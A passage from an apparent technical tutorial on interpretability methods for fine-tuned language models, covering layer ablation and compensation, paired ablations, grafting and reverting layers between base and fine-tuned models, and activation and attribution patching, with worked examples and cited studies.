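A layer can also do important work even if removing it doesn't reduce performance much. Later layers receive different input after the ablation, so their outputs change too, and these changes can partly replace what was lost. This involves no learning, unlike the compensation during training described in the last section.

Researchers measure how much the rest of the network compensates for a removed component by comparing the component's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the total effect of removing it. If a layer contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3.

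McGrath and colleagues made early measurements of how later layers compensate for a removed part, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward part at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. At middle depths, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the favoured token's logit. When one attention part was removed, a later one sometimes contributed more, and some late feed-forward networks that had been lowering the favoured token's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

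Rushing and Nanda then found that models from several families compensate for the removal of a single attention head on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, sometimes excessive, and varied greatly from token to token. The final rescaling alone could make up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers, though they treat that figure as a rough guide. Some of the apparent takeover by other components is therefore just amplification of whatever remains.

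More recent work breaks the response into parts. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences about two people, Mary and John, who visit a shop together, after which John hands someone a drink. The sentence breaks off before the recipient's name, and the model should supply "Mary". They removed attention heads that retrieve the right name and accounted for the harm $H$ to the logit difference as

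$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution removed, $R$ is the reduction in how strongly some heads suppress the correct name, $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the change due to the final rescaling. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model's response restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

The amount of compensation depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that, for a direct loss of 0.5, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while Pythia-12B still had a net loss of about 0.38. Greater harm from an ablation in a larger model therefore doesn't show that the removed part contributed more to that model's output.

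Base and fine-tuned models have the same size, but they can still compensate differently. Ahmad and colleagues studied models judging whether statements were true or false, and compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The same components responded in both, but relative to the margin that the ablation destroyed, they restored more in the base models:

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
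|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

Compensation by later layers could distort the comparison for layer 14. Suppose that removing the layer takes away 10 units of margin in both models before compensation, and that later layers restore 25% of this loss in the base model but 10% in the fine-tuned one. The measured margin would fall by 7.5 units in the base model and 9 in the fine-tuned one. A researcher might conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more dependent on what layer 14 computes, when it had only made later layers compensate less.

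Ahmad and colleagues also dispute the idea that later components take over only after a failure. In their four instruction-tuned models, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the change in the earlier signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed that signal. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the right logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 of what the layer adds, so that together they contribute 0.3. Removing the layer lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron then has nothing to subtract. This looks as if the network repaired 70% of the damage.

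This explanation fits their task well, but they chose components whose weights pointed to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The measurements also cover only a single next token. Compensation over a whole written solution could be stronger or weaker, because the model can later correct a mistake or build on it.

### Removing layers in pairs

Ablating a layer may reduce performance only slightly, either because the layer contributes little or because the rest of the network compensates for its absence. A small drop shows that the model can do without the layer on that test, but not that the intact model makes no use of it.

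*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Removing the three main heads that supply the right name lowered that name's logit advantage only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the backup heads at their original outputs, the advantage fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately.

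They also prove that a backup can be impossible to recognise in the intact network. If it contributes nothing until the main part fails, it can match an unused part in its activation, in the effect of removing it alone and in the output's sensitivity to it. The difference appears only after the main part is removed.

For two layers $i$ and $j$, the interaction is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone:

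$$I_{ij} = \text{loss}_{ij} - \text{loss}_i - \text{loss}_j$$

Suppose that skipping layer 12 lowers the hypothetical fine-tuned model's score by 3 points and skipping layer 17 lowers it by 4, but skipping both lowers it by 45. The interaction is 38 points (45 − 3 − 4). Once layer 12 is skipped, also skipping layer 17 lowers the score by another 42 points instead of 4. A researcher who tested only one layer at a time would have dismissed both.

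A positive interaction doesn't always mean that one layer backs up another. Removing only the neuron that subtracts 0.7 in the earlier example raises the logit by 0.7, and removing both components lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is $0.3 - 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7$, although there is no backup. The effect of removing the neuron alone distinguishes this case from backup, since removing a backup alone would change the logit little.

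Removing two layers may also disturb the stream so much that later layers fail for reasons unrelated to the skill. The researcher should therefore try other pairs at similar depths and run each pair on the unrelated task. In a strict control of this kind, Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, then looked for backups that became more important after each removal. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time when the real main heads were removed, but only 40% of the time when the other sets were removed. Chance would give 50%.

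A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and dividing a 5% error rate among them means an effect must be about 3.9 standard errors to count as significant. If the question is only about layer 14, it's more practical to keep that layer out and remove each of the other 31 in turn. Removing pairs can still miss a skill that three layers can each supply, because at least one of the three always remains. The same paired test is also needed on the base model, because a backup found only in the fine-tuned model may have come from fine-tuning, while one found in both was probably there already.

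## Exchanging layers between the base and the fine-tuned model

Ablation shows which layers the fine-tuned model needs, whether or not fine-tuning changed them. To find out which changes improved the capability, a researcher can exchange layers between the base and fine-tuned models. This is the most direct test because it alters only what fine-tuning altered.

If $W_l$ stands for the base weights of layer $l$ and $\Delta W_l$ for the change that fine-tuning made, the layers of every hybrid model have the weights

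$$W_l + m_l\,\Delta W_l \qquad \text{with } m_l = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

Setting every $m_l$ to 0 gives the base model's layers, and setting every $m_l$ to 1 gives the fine-tuned ones. A 32-layer model has over four billion hybrids, so the researcher has to choose a few to test. If the developer used low-rank adapters, the researcher can make a hybrid just by switching off the adapters in some layers.

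### Reverting and grafting

Reverting tests whether the changes in a block of layers are necessary for the gain:

1. Load the fine-tuned model.
2. Put the base weights back into the block and leave every other layer alone.
3. Run the test without further training and work out what share of the gain has gone.

Grafting tests whether those changes are sufficient:

1. Load the base model.
2. Copy the fine-tuned weights into the block and leave every other layer alone.
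3. Run the same test and work out the recovery fraction.

Suppose that reverting the late layers (22 to 32) of the hypothetical model lowers its score from 70% to 45%, and that grafting them into the base model raises its score from 40% to 48%. Then

$$\text{share of the gain lost by reverting} = \frac{70-45}{30} \approx 0.83$$

$$\text{recovery fraction from grafting} = \frac{48-40}{30} \approx 0.27$$

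The loss of 0.83 supports the claim that most of the gain depends on the changes in the late layers when the other layers keep their changes. It doesn't show that the late layers solve the problems, because the middle layers might have learned to solve them and to output the result in a form that only the fine-tuned late layers can use.

The recovery of 0.27 means that the changes to the late layers produce about a quarter of the gain when the early and middle layers come from the base model. Even that estimate is uncertain with 100 problems. If the graft corrected 14 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the 8-point difference would be 4.4 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

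The two numbers can differ because the rest of the network differs between the tests. The reverted model is the same as the base model with the fine-tuned early and middle layers grafted in. It scores 45%, so the early and middle changes add 5 points by themselves. The late changes add 8 by themselves. All the changes together add 30, so 17 points appear only when both sets are present, which is an interaction between the blocks. A researcher who reported only the reverting result could claim that the late layers carry 83% of the gain, while one who reported only the grafting result could claim 27%.

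Reverting can also cause damage unrelated to the new skill, because the base model's late layers now receive input from fine-tuned middle layers that they were not trained with. To check for this, one can again count the old and new problems separately. If the reverted model solves the 40 old problems and 5 of the new ones, it has lost the new skill and little else. If it solves 27 old and 18 new ones, it has lost about a third of the problems that both original models could solve, and much of the drop is probably damage.

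It helps to revert blocks as well as single layers. In the invented model, reverting layer 30 alone lowered the score by one point, but reverting the whole late block lowered it by 25.

Real models can show the opposite pattern, with changes that are sufficient for much of the gain but not necessary for it. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) exchanged layers 13 to 18 between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraMedical, a version further trained on medicine. (This is a different group from the one that studied surgical fine-tuning.) On 1,273 medical exam questions, the Llama model scored 63.2% and UltraMedical 73.0%. Putting UltraMedical's six layers into the Llama model raised its score to 69.6%, but putting the Llama model's six layers into UltraMedical did not lower its score, which rose slightly to 73.8%.

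| Layers exchanged | Recovery fraction from grafting | Share of the gain lost by reverting |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers of the running example (invented) | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Layers 13 to 18 of UltraMedical | 0.66 | -0.09 |

Reverting layers 13 to 18 of UltraMedical gives the same model as grafting its other 26 layers into the parent. Those 26 layers alone therefore produce the whole gain, while the six alone produce about two thirds of it. The 95% interval for the reverting result includes losses of up to about 14% of the gain. A claim that medical knowledge "is in layers 13 to 18" would pass the grafting test here but fail the reverting test.

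### Where the test comes from

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, used an early form of reverting on image classifiers. (This is a different Zhang group.) They trained a network, reset one layer to its initial random weights, and tested the network again without retraining. Resetting the layers they called critical lowered accuracy to chance, while resetting those they called ambient did almost no harm. Giving a layer new random weights generally did more harm than restoring its initial ones, so the rest of the network could depend on a layer's particular initial weights even when training had hardly improved them.

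The classifier started as a random network that could do nothing, so any layer that had to change was critical to everything it could do after training. Fine-tuning starts from a competent model, and reverting a layer leaves the model's older abilities in place. Reverting a layer therefore tests only how much that layer matters to what the new training added.

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) used grafting in the opposite direction to locate skills. They exchanged individual weights rather than layers, with a separate $m$ for each weight, in models that read text in both directions. They used an optimisation procedure to search for a small set of weights whose fine-tuned values would make the base model perform well. About 0.01% of the weights were enough to reach more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

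That percentage includes whatever the base model could already do, so it isn't a recovery fraction. In the running example, 95% of the fine-tuned score is 66.5%, which corresponds to a recovery fraction of 0.88. The search also complicates the result, because choosing among millions of weights to improve a task score is a kind of training. Ren's experiments with deleted weights show how much a model can learn from on-off choices alone. The selected weights are sufficient when grafted, but the fine-tuned model may also depend on many others.

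The same experiments give another reason not to choose weights by how much they changed. Panigrahi and colleagues compared the weights found by the search with an equal number of the most-changed weights on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When few weights could be exchanged, those found by the search did much better.

### Moving a span of layers from a reasoning model

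In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues tested whether the position of a graft matters. They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set contained a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained to reason at length. They copied a block of consecutive layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned model, called the host, and tested the host without further training.

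To choose the span, they used CKA to measure how similar the activations at different points in a network were, then reduced the table of similarities to one coordinate per layer. They took the span where this coordinate differed most between the base and reasoning models, which covered 15% to 35% of the layers. The shift in this coordinate was unrelated to the size of the weight change, with a median rank correlation of -0.014.

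Grafting the chosen span raised accuracy by 3.2 points on 87 problems from MATH500, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. As a control, Lee and colleagues moved a window of the same width through the network two layers at a time and grafted the layers it covered at each step. Accuracy rose with the overlap between the window and the chosen span. On average, grafting windows that did not overlap the span made the host worse.

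The chosen span beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, and also beat equally wide spans placed where the weights had changed most. With the chosen span swapped in, the host still solved 91.9% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 82.2% for spans that didn't overlap the chosen one. It also solved 18.1% of the problems it had previously failed, compared with 10.0%. It is therefore hard to explain the gain as something that replacing any small set of layers would produce.

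But beating the average position is a weaker result than beating every position. When Lee and colleagues later grafted reasoning layers into UltraMedical, layers 10 to 17 improved mathematics more than the chosen layers, 15 to 22. The confidence intervals are also too narrow for a general claim, because they come from three rounds of generated answers and don't account for the chance selection of test problems, of which each AIME has only 30.

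The experiment also differs from a plain graft, because the host isn't the base model. If $\Delta W^{\text{inst}}$ and $\Delta W^{\text{reas}}$ are the changes from instruction tuning and from reasoning training, the exchange replaces

$$W + \Delta W^{\text{inst}} \quad \text{with} \quad W + \Delta W^{\text{reas}}$$

in the span. It removes one set of changes while adding the other. A graft that lowers accuracy may therefore have removed useful instruction tuning, even if the reasoning changes there do no harm. Lee and colleagues chose this host because base models follow test prompts unreliably, which is a sensible reason, but it makes the position sweep harder to interpret.

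The results also don't always show reasoning ability passing from one model to the other. On the 413 remaining MATH500 problems, accuracy rose in five of the six hosts, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Two of the six reasoning models scored below their hosts on these problems, so there was no gain to recover, yet one of those hosts still improved. The grafts also made answers longer on average. When the researchers forced five of the unmodified hosts to keep writing, two did better on the 87 problems than with the graft, though on AIME the graft was better in four of the five. Longer answers could therefore account for part of the improvement in some hosts.

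### Exchanging weights at some tokens only

Ordinary grafting uses a layer's new weights at every position in the text. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic weight grafting, which uses the new weights only at chosen positions. The program processes the text one token at a time and loads either the base or the fine-tuned weights for each component at each token. Attention still carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, even when different weights produced it.

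They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT2-XL and Gemma 1.1 2B on roughly 10,000 short texts about 1,000 invented films with real actors. They tested whether each model could name the co-star when completing a sentence such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely next tokens, because the sentence could also continue with a word such as "the".

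With fine-tuned weights in all layers at the first actor's name and at the last token, and base weights everywhere else, the models recovered nearly the full fine-tuned performance. The opposite arrangement, with fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, gave almost nothing. Nief and colleagues conclude that the models use two routes:

- **Enrichment:** the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing the first actor's name, and the base weights can then retrieve it at the last token. This route alone reached 28% in GPT2-XL.
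- **Recall:** the base weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights supply the co-star at the last token. This route alone reached 53% in Gemma, whose fully fine-tuned version scored 100%.

A layer can therefore matter for a new fact at one position and not at another. Exchanging whole layers mixes the two routes, and reverting only the layers used for recall might do little harm in a model with strong enrichment.

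One experiment compared two fine-tuned models to find where recall happens. One model was trained on each pair of actors in both orders and the other in only one order. A model that learns a fact in one order generally can't use it in the other, so both models had learned the type of sentence, but only one had learned the fact in the tested order. In Gemma and Llama, most of the fine-tuned performance returned when that model's feed-forward networks and attention output matrices were copied into the other model, in the last quarter of the layers and at the last token only. The attention output matrix converts the attention heads' combined output into the vector added to the residual stream. Leaving out these matrices lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama, according to *Localizing Finetuned Information in Transformers*, a summary of the work.

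This is fairly good evidence that late layers supply the new fact by the recall route, because the comparison model controls for familiarity with the task. But the evidence is specific to short facts in repeated sentence patterns. When Gemma was fine-tuned on real articles about 20 recent films, the two positions together still recovered nearly everything, but each route was weaker by itself. Lowering the learning rate tenfold and mixing ordinary text into the training also weakened the separate routes. The redundancy may therefore come partly from heavy training on near-identical sentences.

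### Moving a layer's output or its weights

Instead of moving a layer's weights, a researcher can run the fine-tuned model, save the layer's output and insert it into the base model. The two operations sound alike but insert different vectors. If $f_l$ is again what layer $l$ adds to the stream and $x_l$ its input, with primes for the fine-tuned model, then

$$\text{moving the weights inserts } f'_l(x_l) \qquad \text{moving the output inserts } f'_l(x'_l)$$

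The moved output also contains the effects of every change to earlier layers, because the fine-tuned model's earlier layers produced the input $x'_l$. Suppose fine-tuning trained layer 9 to mark quantities, and layer 20, whose weights didn't change, copies the marks to where the model produces its answer. Moving layer 20's output into the base model would help, but moving its weights would do nothing because both models have the same weights in that layer.

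Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tried both operations on single attention heads. They compared early and final checkpoints of the same pretraining run rather than a base and a fine-tuned model, but the same logic applies. The model should complete the sentence about Mary and John with the name mentioned only once. Three Pythia models ranked the repeated name higher early in training and the correct name higher by the end, partly because one head in each model lowered the repeated name's logit.

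They copied that head's final weights into the early model, which then computed the head's output from its own input. In a separate experiment, they inserted the head's output from the final model. The table gives the share of the gap in logit difference between the early and final models that each method closed. The shares for outputs are calculated from the reported changes of 0.583 and 0.752 logits.

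| Model | Head's weights moved | Head's output moved | Weights of eight random heads moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 35.3% | 13% | -4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 67.9% | 20% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 40.5% | Not reported | 5.9% |

The random heads are a strict control, since moving eight of them had much less effect than moving the one head being tested. As a control for the outputs, inserting the output of another head of similar size added 0.013 logits at 160M and subtracted 0.351 at 410M. The model still preferred the wrong name after the early head's own output was multiplied by 16, so the head had learned a different computation, not just a stronger one.

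The weights helped more than the output, which is surprising because the final model's output should carry the benefit of all its better-trained earlier layers. Perhaps the early model represents names differently, so an output computed from its own stream suits it better than one made for the final model. The experiments may also have differed in which token positions they altered. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two experiments as answers to different questions and don't rank them.

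In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for instruction tuning, using three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They moved one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at a time from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. They used six tasks from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas.

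They didn't score every transplant by the text it produced. They first found the average difference that an instruction makes to the residual stream of the tuned model at a chosen middle or late layer. The score $F$ was how closely the altered model's stream at that layer lined up with this direction, and the effect of moving the weights of component $c$ was

$$E(c) = \text{average over inputs of } \frac{F(\text{base model with } c \text{ grafted}) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{tuned model}) - F(\text{base model})}$$

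This is a recovery fraction measured inside the network. It is calculated separately for each input and then averaged, so a few inputs on which the two models hardly differ could distort the average because their denominators are small.

For the capital-letters task, moving outputs between the models identified attention heads in the middle layers, while moving weights identified neurons in shallow layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the shallow neurons produce the signal to follow the instruction and the middle heads gather it and pass it on, which fits the difference between moving outputs and moving weights.

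To check this, they traced which earlier neurons supplied the important heads. Averaged over the top 20 heads, 34% to 37% of these neurons matched those that weight patching had found. But some agreement is to be expected, because the tracing score multiplies weight changes by gradients, much like the quick estimate they use for weight patching. The six tasks were also limited to those for which they could find a usable direction in the stream. Because the measure can't detect useful changes in layers after the chosen one, they measured those layers separately, by how close the next-token predictions came to the tuned model's, and found late neurons that turned the signal into the required text.

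The quick estimate is necessary because there are so many neurons. It adds up, over all the weights $p$ in a component, the change in the weight times the gradient of the score:

$$F(\text{base model with } c \text{ grafted}) - F(\text{base model}) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta W_p \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial W_p}$$

Testing every neuron of the 13-billion-parameter model exactly took about 20 days on three graphics cards, while the estimate took 28 seconds. But only 49% of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact test's top 1,000, compared with 80% for the smallest model. The estimate is useful for choosing candidates, which then need an exact test.

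### When exchanged layers don't fit

A hybrid can perform worse than both models it came from. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, its output is $y = ab$, and the right output is 4. The base model has $a = b = 1$ and outputs 1. The fine-tuned model has $a = b = -2$ and outputs 4. Each hybrid has one weight of 1 and one of $-2$, so it outputs $-2$, which is further from 4 than the base model's output. The recovery fraction is $-1$ for either graft, even though both layers' changes were necessary.

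In this example, the sign of the signal between the layers is arbitrary as long as both layers use the same one, and training changed both layers at once. Real fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than this, which is probably why so many hybrids work at all. Still, layers that train together can adapt to each other. In the encoder experiment, for example, copying the early layers brought no benefit, even though those layers had to change.

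In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the same problem may have grown during training. They took layers 8 to 14 from eight successive stages of OLMo 3 7B's fine-tuning and grafted each set into the base model. The improvement on the 87 mathematics problems reached 14.6 points with layers from step 20,000, then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 with layers from the last two stages. The fine-tuned model was still improving on AIME over much of this period. Later versions of these layers may rely more on changes elsewhere in the network, but gains in single rounds of testing ranged from -4.6 to 24.1 points, so noise could explain some of the fall.

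When exchanged layers don't fit the rest of the network, the problem is often visible in the generated text, so any exchange experiment should include reading a sample of answers. Grafting the last eight layers of the reasoning model into UltraMedical sharply lowered its medical accuracy and often made it repeat itself. Nief and colleagues found that some of their hybrids gave most of the probability to common words and punctuation, perhaps because the mixture left the model with little information about the next token.

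Normalisation can cause a mismatch even when each direction in the stream has the same meaning in both models. Each layer rescales the stream, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If fine-tuning doubled the size of a signal written by layer 13 and halved the matching normalisation weight in layer 14, the two changes would cancel in the fine-tuned model. In a hybrid with only one of the two fine-tuned layers, layer 14 would receive the signal at twice or half its proper strength. The normalisation weights inside a layer should therefore move with it.

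The final normalisation and the output head, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, are not part of any layer, so the researcher has to assign them separately, like the token table. Nief and colleagues normally used the base model's output head, then repeated the test with the fine-tuned one. The overall pattern was the same, but grafting only at the first actor's name scored higher with the fine-tuned head. In the running example, the researcher could give every model the fine-tuned head and remeasure the base layers' score as the new lower reference. If that score rose from 40% to 44%, a graft that reached 48% would have recovered 4 of the remaining 26 points, or 0.15 of the gain rather than 0.27.

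Another way to deal with poor fit is to train the hybrid a little. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026), a method for moving trained layers between models, trains the transplanted layers together with one layer on each side. With three transplanted layers in GPT-2, this means training about 28.5% of the weights. This makes sense if the aim is a working model, but it spoils the test because the training could teach the skill again. Researchers should score the hybrid before this extra training. A control with the base model's own layers in the same place and the same extra training would then show how much of any later improvement came from the transplant.

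## Patching activations within one model

Activation patching tests how a fine-tuned model uses its layers to solve a particular problem, whereas exchanging weights shows which changes produce the gain. A researcher runs one model on two inputs with different answers, without changing its weights, then copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes.

### The three runs

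Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. **Clean run:** give the model the clean input and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** give it a similar input with a different answer and record the output.
3. **Patched run:** repeat the corrupted run, but replace one activation with its saved clean value and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

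Suppose that the clean input for the invented fine-tuned model is "Tom has 7 apples and gains 5. He now has" and the corrupted input has "loses" instead of "gains". The right answers are 12 and 2, and the score is the logit of 12 minus the logit of 2. It is $+4$ in the clean run and $-2$ in the corrupted run. Restoring the clean output of layer 14 at the last token brings it to $+1$ (all invented numbers). The normalised effect is

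$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5$$

This measure resembles the recovery fraction, but compares two inputs to one model instead of two models. An effect of 0.5 means that restoring layer 14's output closes half the gap between the answers for gaining and losing apples, not that layer 14 accounts for half of what fine-tuning added. If the same patch has the same effect in the base model, the layer probably already had this role before fine-tuning.

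The result also depends on what the two inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find components that deal with the person, but not components that establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. In the apple problem, a layer that learned to recognise a calculation during fine-tuning would be equally active for gains and losses, so patching it would show no effect even if the whole improvement from fine-tuning depended on it.

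### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain the answer. It is the version of ablation that replaces a layer's output with its output on another input, chosen to differ from the original in one respect.

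If corrupting layer 14's output lowers the clean run's logit difference from $+4$ to $+3$, it removes only a sixth (0.17) of the gap, whereas restoring that output in the corrupted run closed half of it. Perhaps another layer also carries information about whether Tom gained or lost apples, so the clean run can do without layer 14. The equivalence between reverting some layers and grafting the rest doesn't hold for activations, because the layers after a patch recompute their outputs.

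A published effect of 1.0 can come from either corrupting or restoring activations. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, it means that corrupting a component completely removes the preference for the better answer. In a restoring experiment, it means that the patch completely restores the clean answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted input is a pair of random words. Corrupting the head's output, the neuron or either word's vector breaks the answer, so noising finds every part. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, but restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

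*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives a standard account of the three runs, but adds that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". The Nobel example is a counterexample, because the head's output contains half of the information needed for the answer, but restoring it still has no effect.

### Why patching the stream at layer 20 doesn't test layer 20

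Many experiments restore the whole residual stream after a layer instead of the layer's own output. If $e$ is the token's initial vector and $f_k(x_k)$ what layer $k$ adds in the clean run, the stream after layer 20 is

$$x_{21} = e + \sum_{k=1}^{20} f_k(x_k)$$

Replacing the residual stream after layer 20 with its value from the clean run restores the combined output of the first 20 layers. If the researcher does this at every token, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run, and the effect is 1, meaning full recovery. The same is true after layer 3 or layer 30, so this experiment can't show which layers the capability depends on.

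Restoring the stream at one token is more informative. The table gives invented effects for the last token of the apple problem.

| Layer | Stream after this layer restored | Increase over the previous layer | Only this layer's output restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Testing only the stream after layer 20 would give an effect of 0.92, although the layer itself contributes almost nothing. The other two columns point to layer 14, but they measure different things.

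Restoring the stream just before layer 14 gives that layer a clean stream at the last token, but its attention still reads corrupted streams at the other tokens. Restoring the stream after layer 14 also puts back what its attention collected from those tokens in the clean run. The increase shows how much relevant information layer 14 brings to the last token, but it can miss a layer that calculates with information already there. For example, if the numbers and the verb had arrived by layer 13 and layer 14 did the addition, restoring the stream before layer 14 would be enough, and the increase at layer 14 would be zero.

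Restoring only layer 14's output would detect the addition. But that output comes from the clean run, and a patched component in a late layer "has seen clean versions" of everything before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda put it. Layer 9 might have computed whether to add or subtract, and layer 14 might only have copied that information to the last token. The effect therefore shows what layer 14 outputs, which other layers may have computed.

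Path patching can separate these cases because it lets a restored activation reach only one later component. If layer 9's clean output restores the answer when only layer 14 receives it, layer 9's contribution goes through layer 14. If the clean output restores the answer equally well when layer 14 doesn't receive it, the contribution also takes another route.

### How the metric and the corruption change the result

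Much of current practice comes from Zhang and Nanda's experiments and Heimersheim and Nanda's later advice. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One replaces the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum. The other adds large random noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens, as in causal tracing, the version of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

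On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward networks at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced the landmark instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. A researcher using noise could therefore report a well-defined location for factual recall that someone using replacement would hardly notice. For arithmetic in GPT-J, however, replacement sometimes gave the sharper peak.

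Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and the sentences about Mary and John. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. When a replaced name reverses the two people's roles, the heads keep the same pattern and attend to the other name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, giving them 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides them brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Noise therefore seems to damage the mechanism as well as hide the information, so an effect measured with noise can reflect either.

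The choice of metric matters about as much. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the landmark's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another landmark | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looks more than four times as important as the middle tokens in one experiment, but less important than them in another experiment on the same model.

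Probability exaggerates some effects because it doesn't rise evenly with the logit. Adding 2 to the right token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 30% to about 76%. Measuring probability can also miss components that harm the right answer. After the name was replaced, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to suppress the right name scored $-0.022$, which wasn't extreme enough to count as a detection, although measuring the logit difference did detect it.

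But general damage to the model can also raise the logit difference. If a patch in the apple problem made the model give every number the same logit, the logit difference would go from $-2$ to 0, an apparent effect of 0.33, though the patch would not have made the model any better at solving the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, relying most on the logit difference, and checking whether the right answer's own logit or probability went up. Patching in an activation from an unrelated problem would also help, because it should have no effect if the original result depended on the right information.

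Restoring several layers together can make an effect look more localized than it is. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, respectively. The excess comes from interactions between layers, so it should be attributed to the whole window rather than its central layer. They advise testing single layers first and, where possible, corrupting the input by replacing words instead of adding noise. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only restored clean activations in corrupted runs, not the reverse.

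### Attribution patching

Testing the attention and feed-forward parts of 32 layers at 12 tokens takes 768 patched runs for one pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all 768 effects from two forward runs and one backward pass to compute gradients.

Let $\tilde{a}$ be an activation in the corrupted run, $a$ its value in the clean run, and $F$ the logit difference as a function of that activation. A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

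$$F(a) = F(\tilde{a}) + (a - \tilde{a})^\top \nabla F(\tilde{a}) + \text{terms of second order and higher}$$

Dropping the last terms leaves the estimate

$$F(a) - F(\tilde{a}) \approx (a - \tilde{a})^\top \nabla F(\tilde{a})$$

The backward pass gives $\nabla F$ for every activation at once, and the two forward runs give the differences. Li, Sen and colleagues scored edges this way when they compared change with importance.

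The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the patched activation, so it is good when the patch is small or the later layers respond almost linearly. It fails badly when a component switches on between the two runs. For example, if $F = 10/(1+e^{-a})$ and $a$ is $-5$ in the corrupted run and $5$ in the clean run, the true effect is 9.87. At $-5$ the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.066, so the estimate is $10 \times 0.066 \approx 0.66$, about 7% of the true effect. A researcher who kept only the components with the highest estimates could therefore discard the network's most important one.

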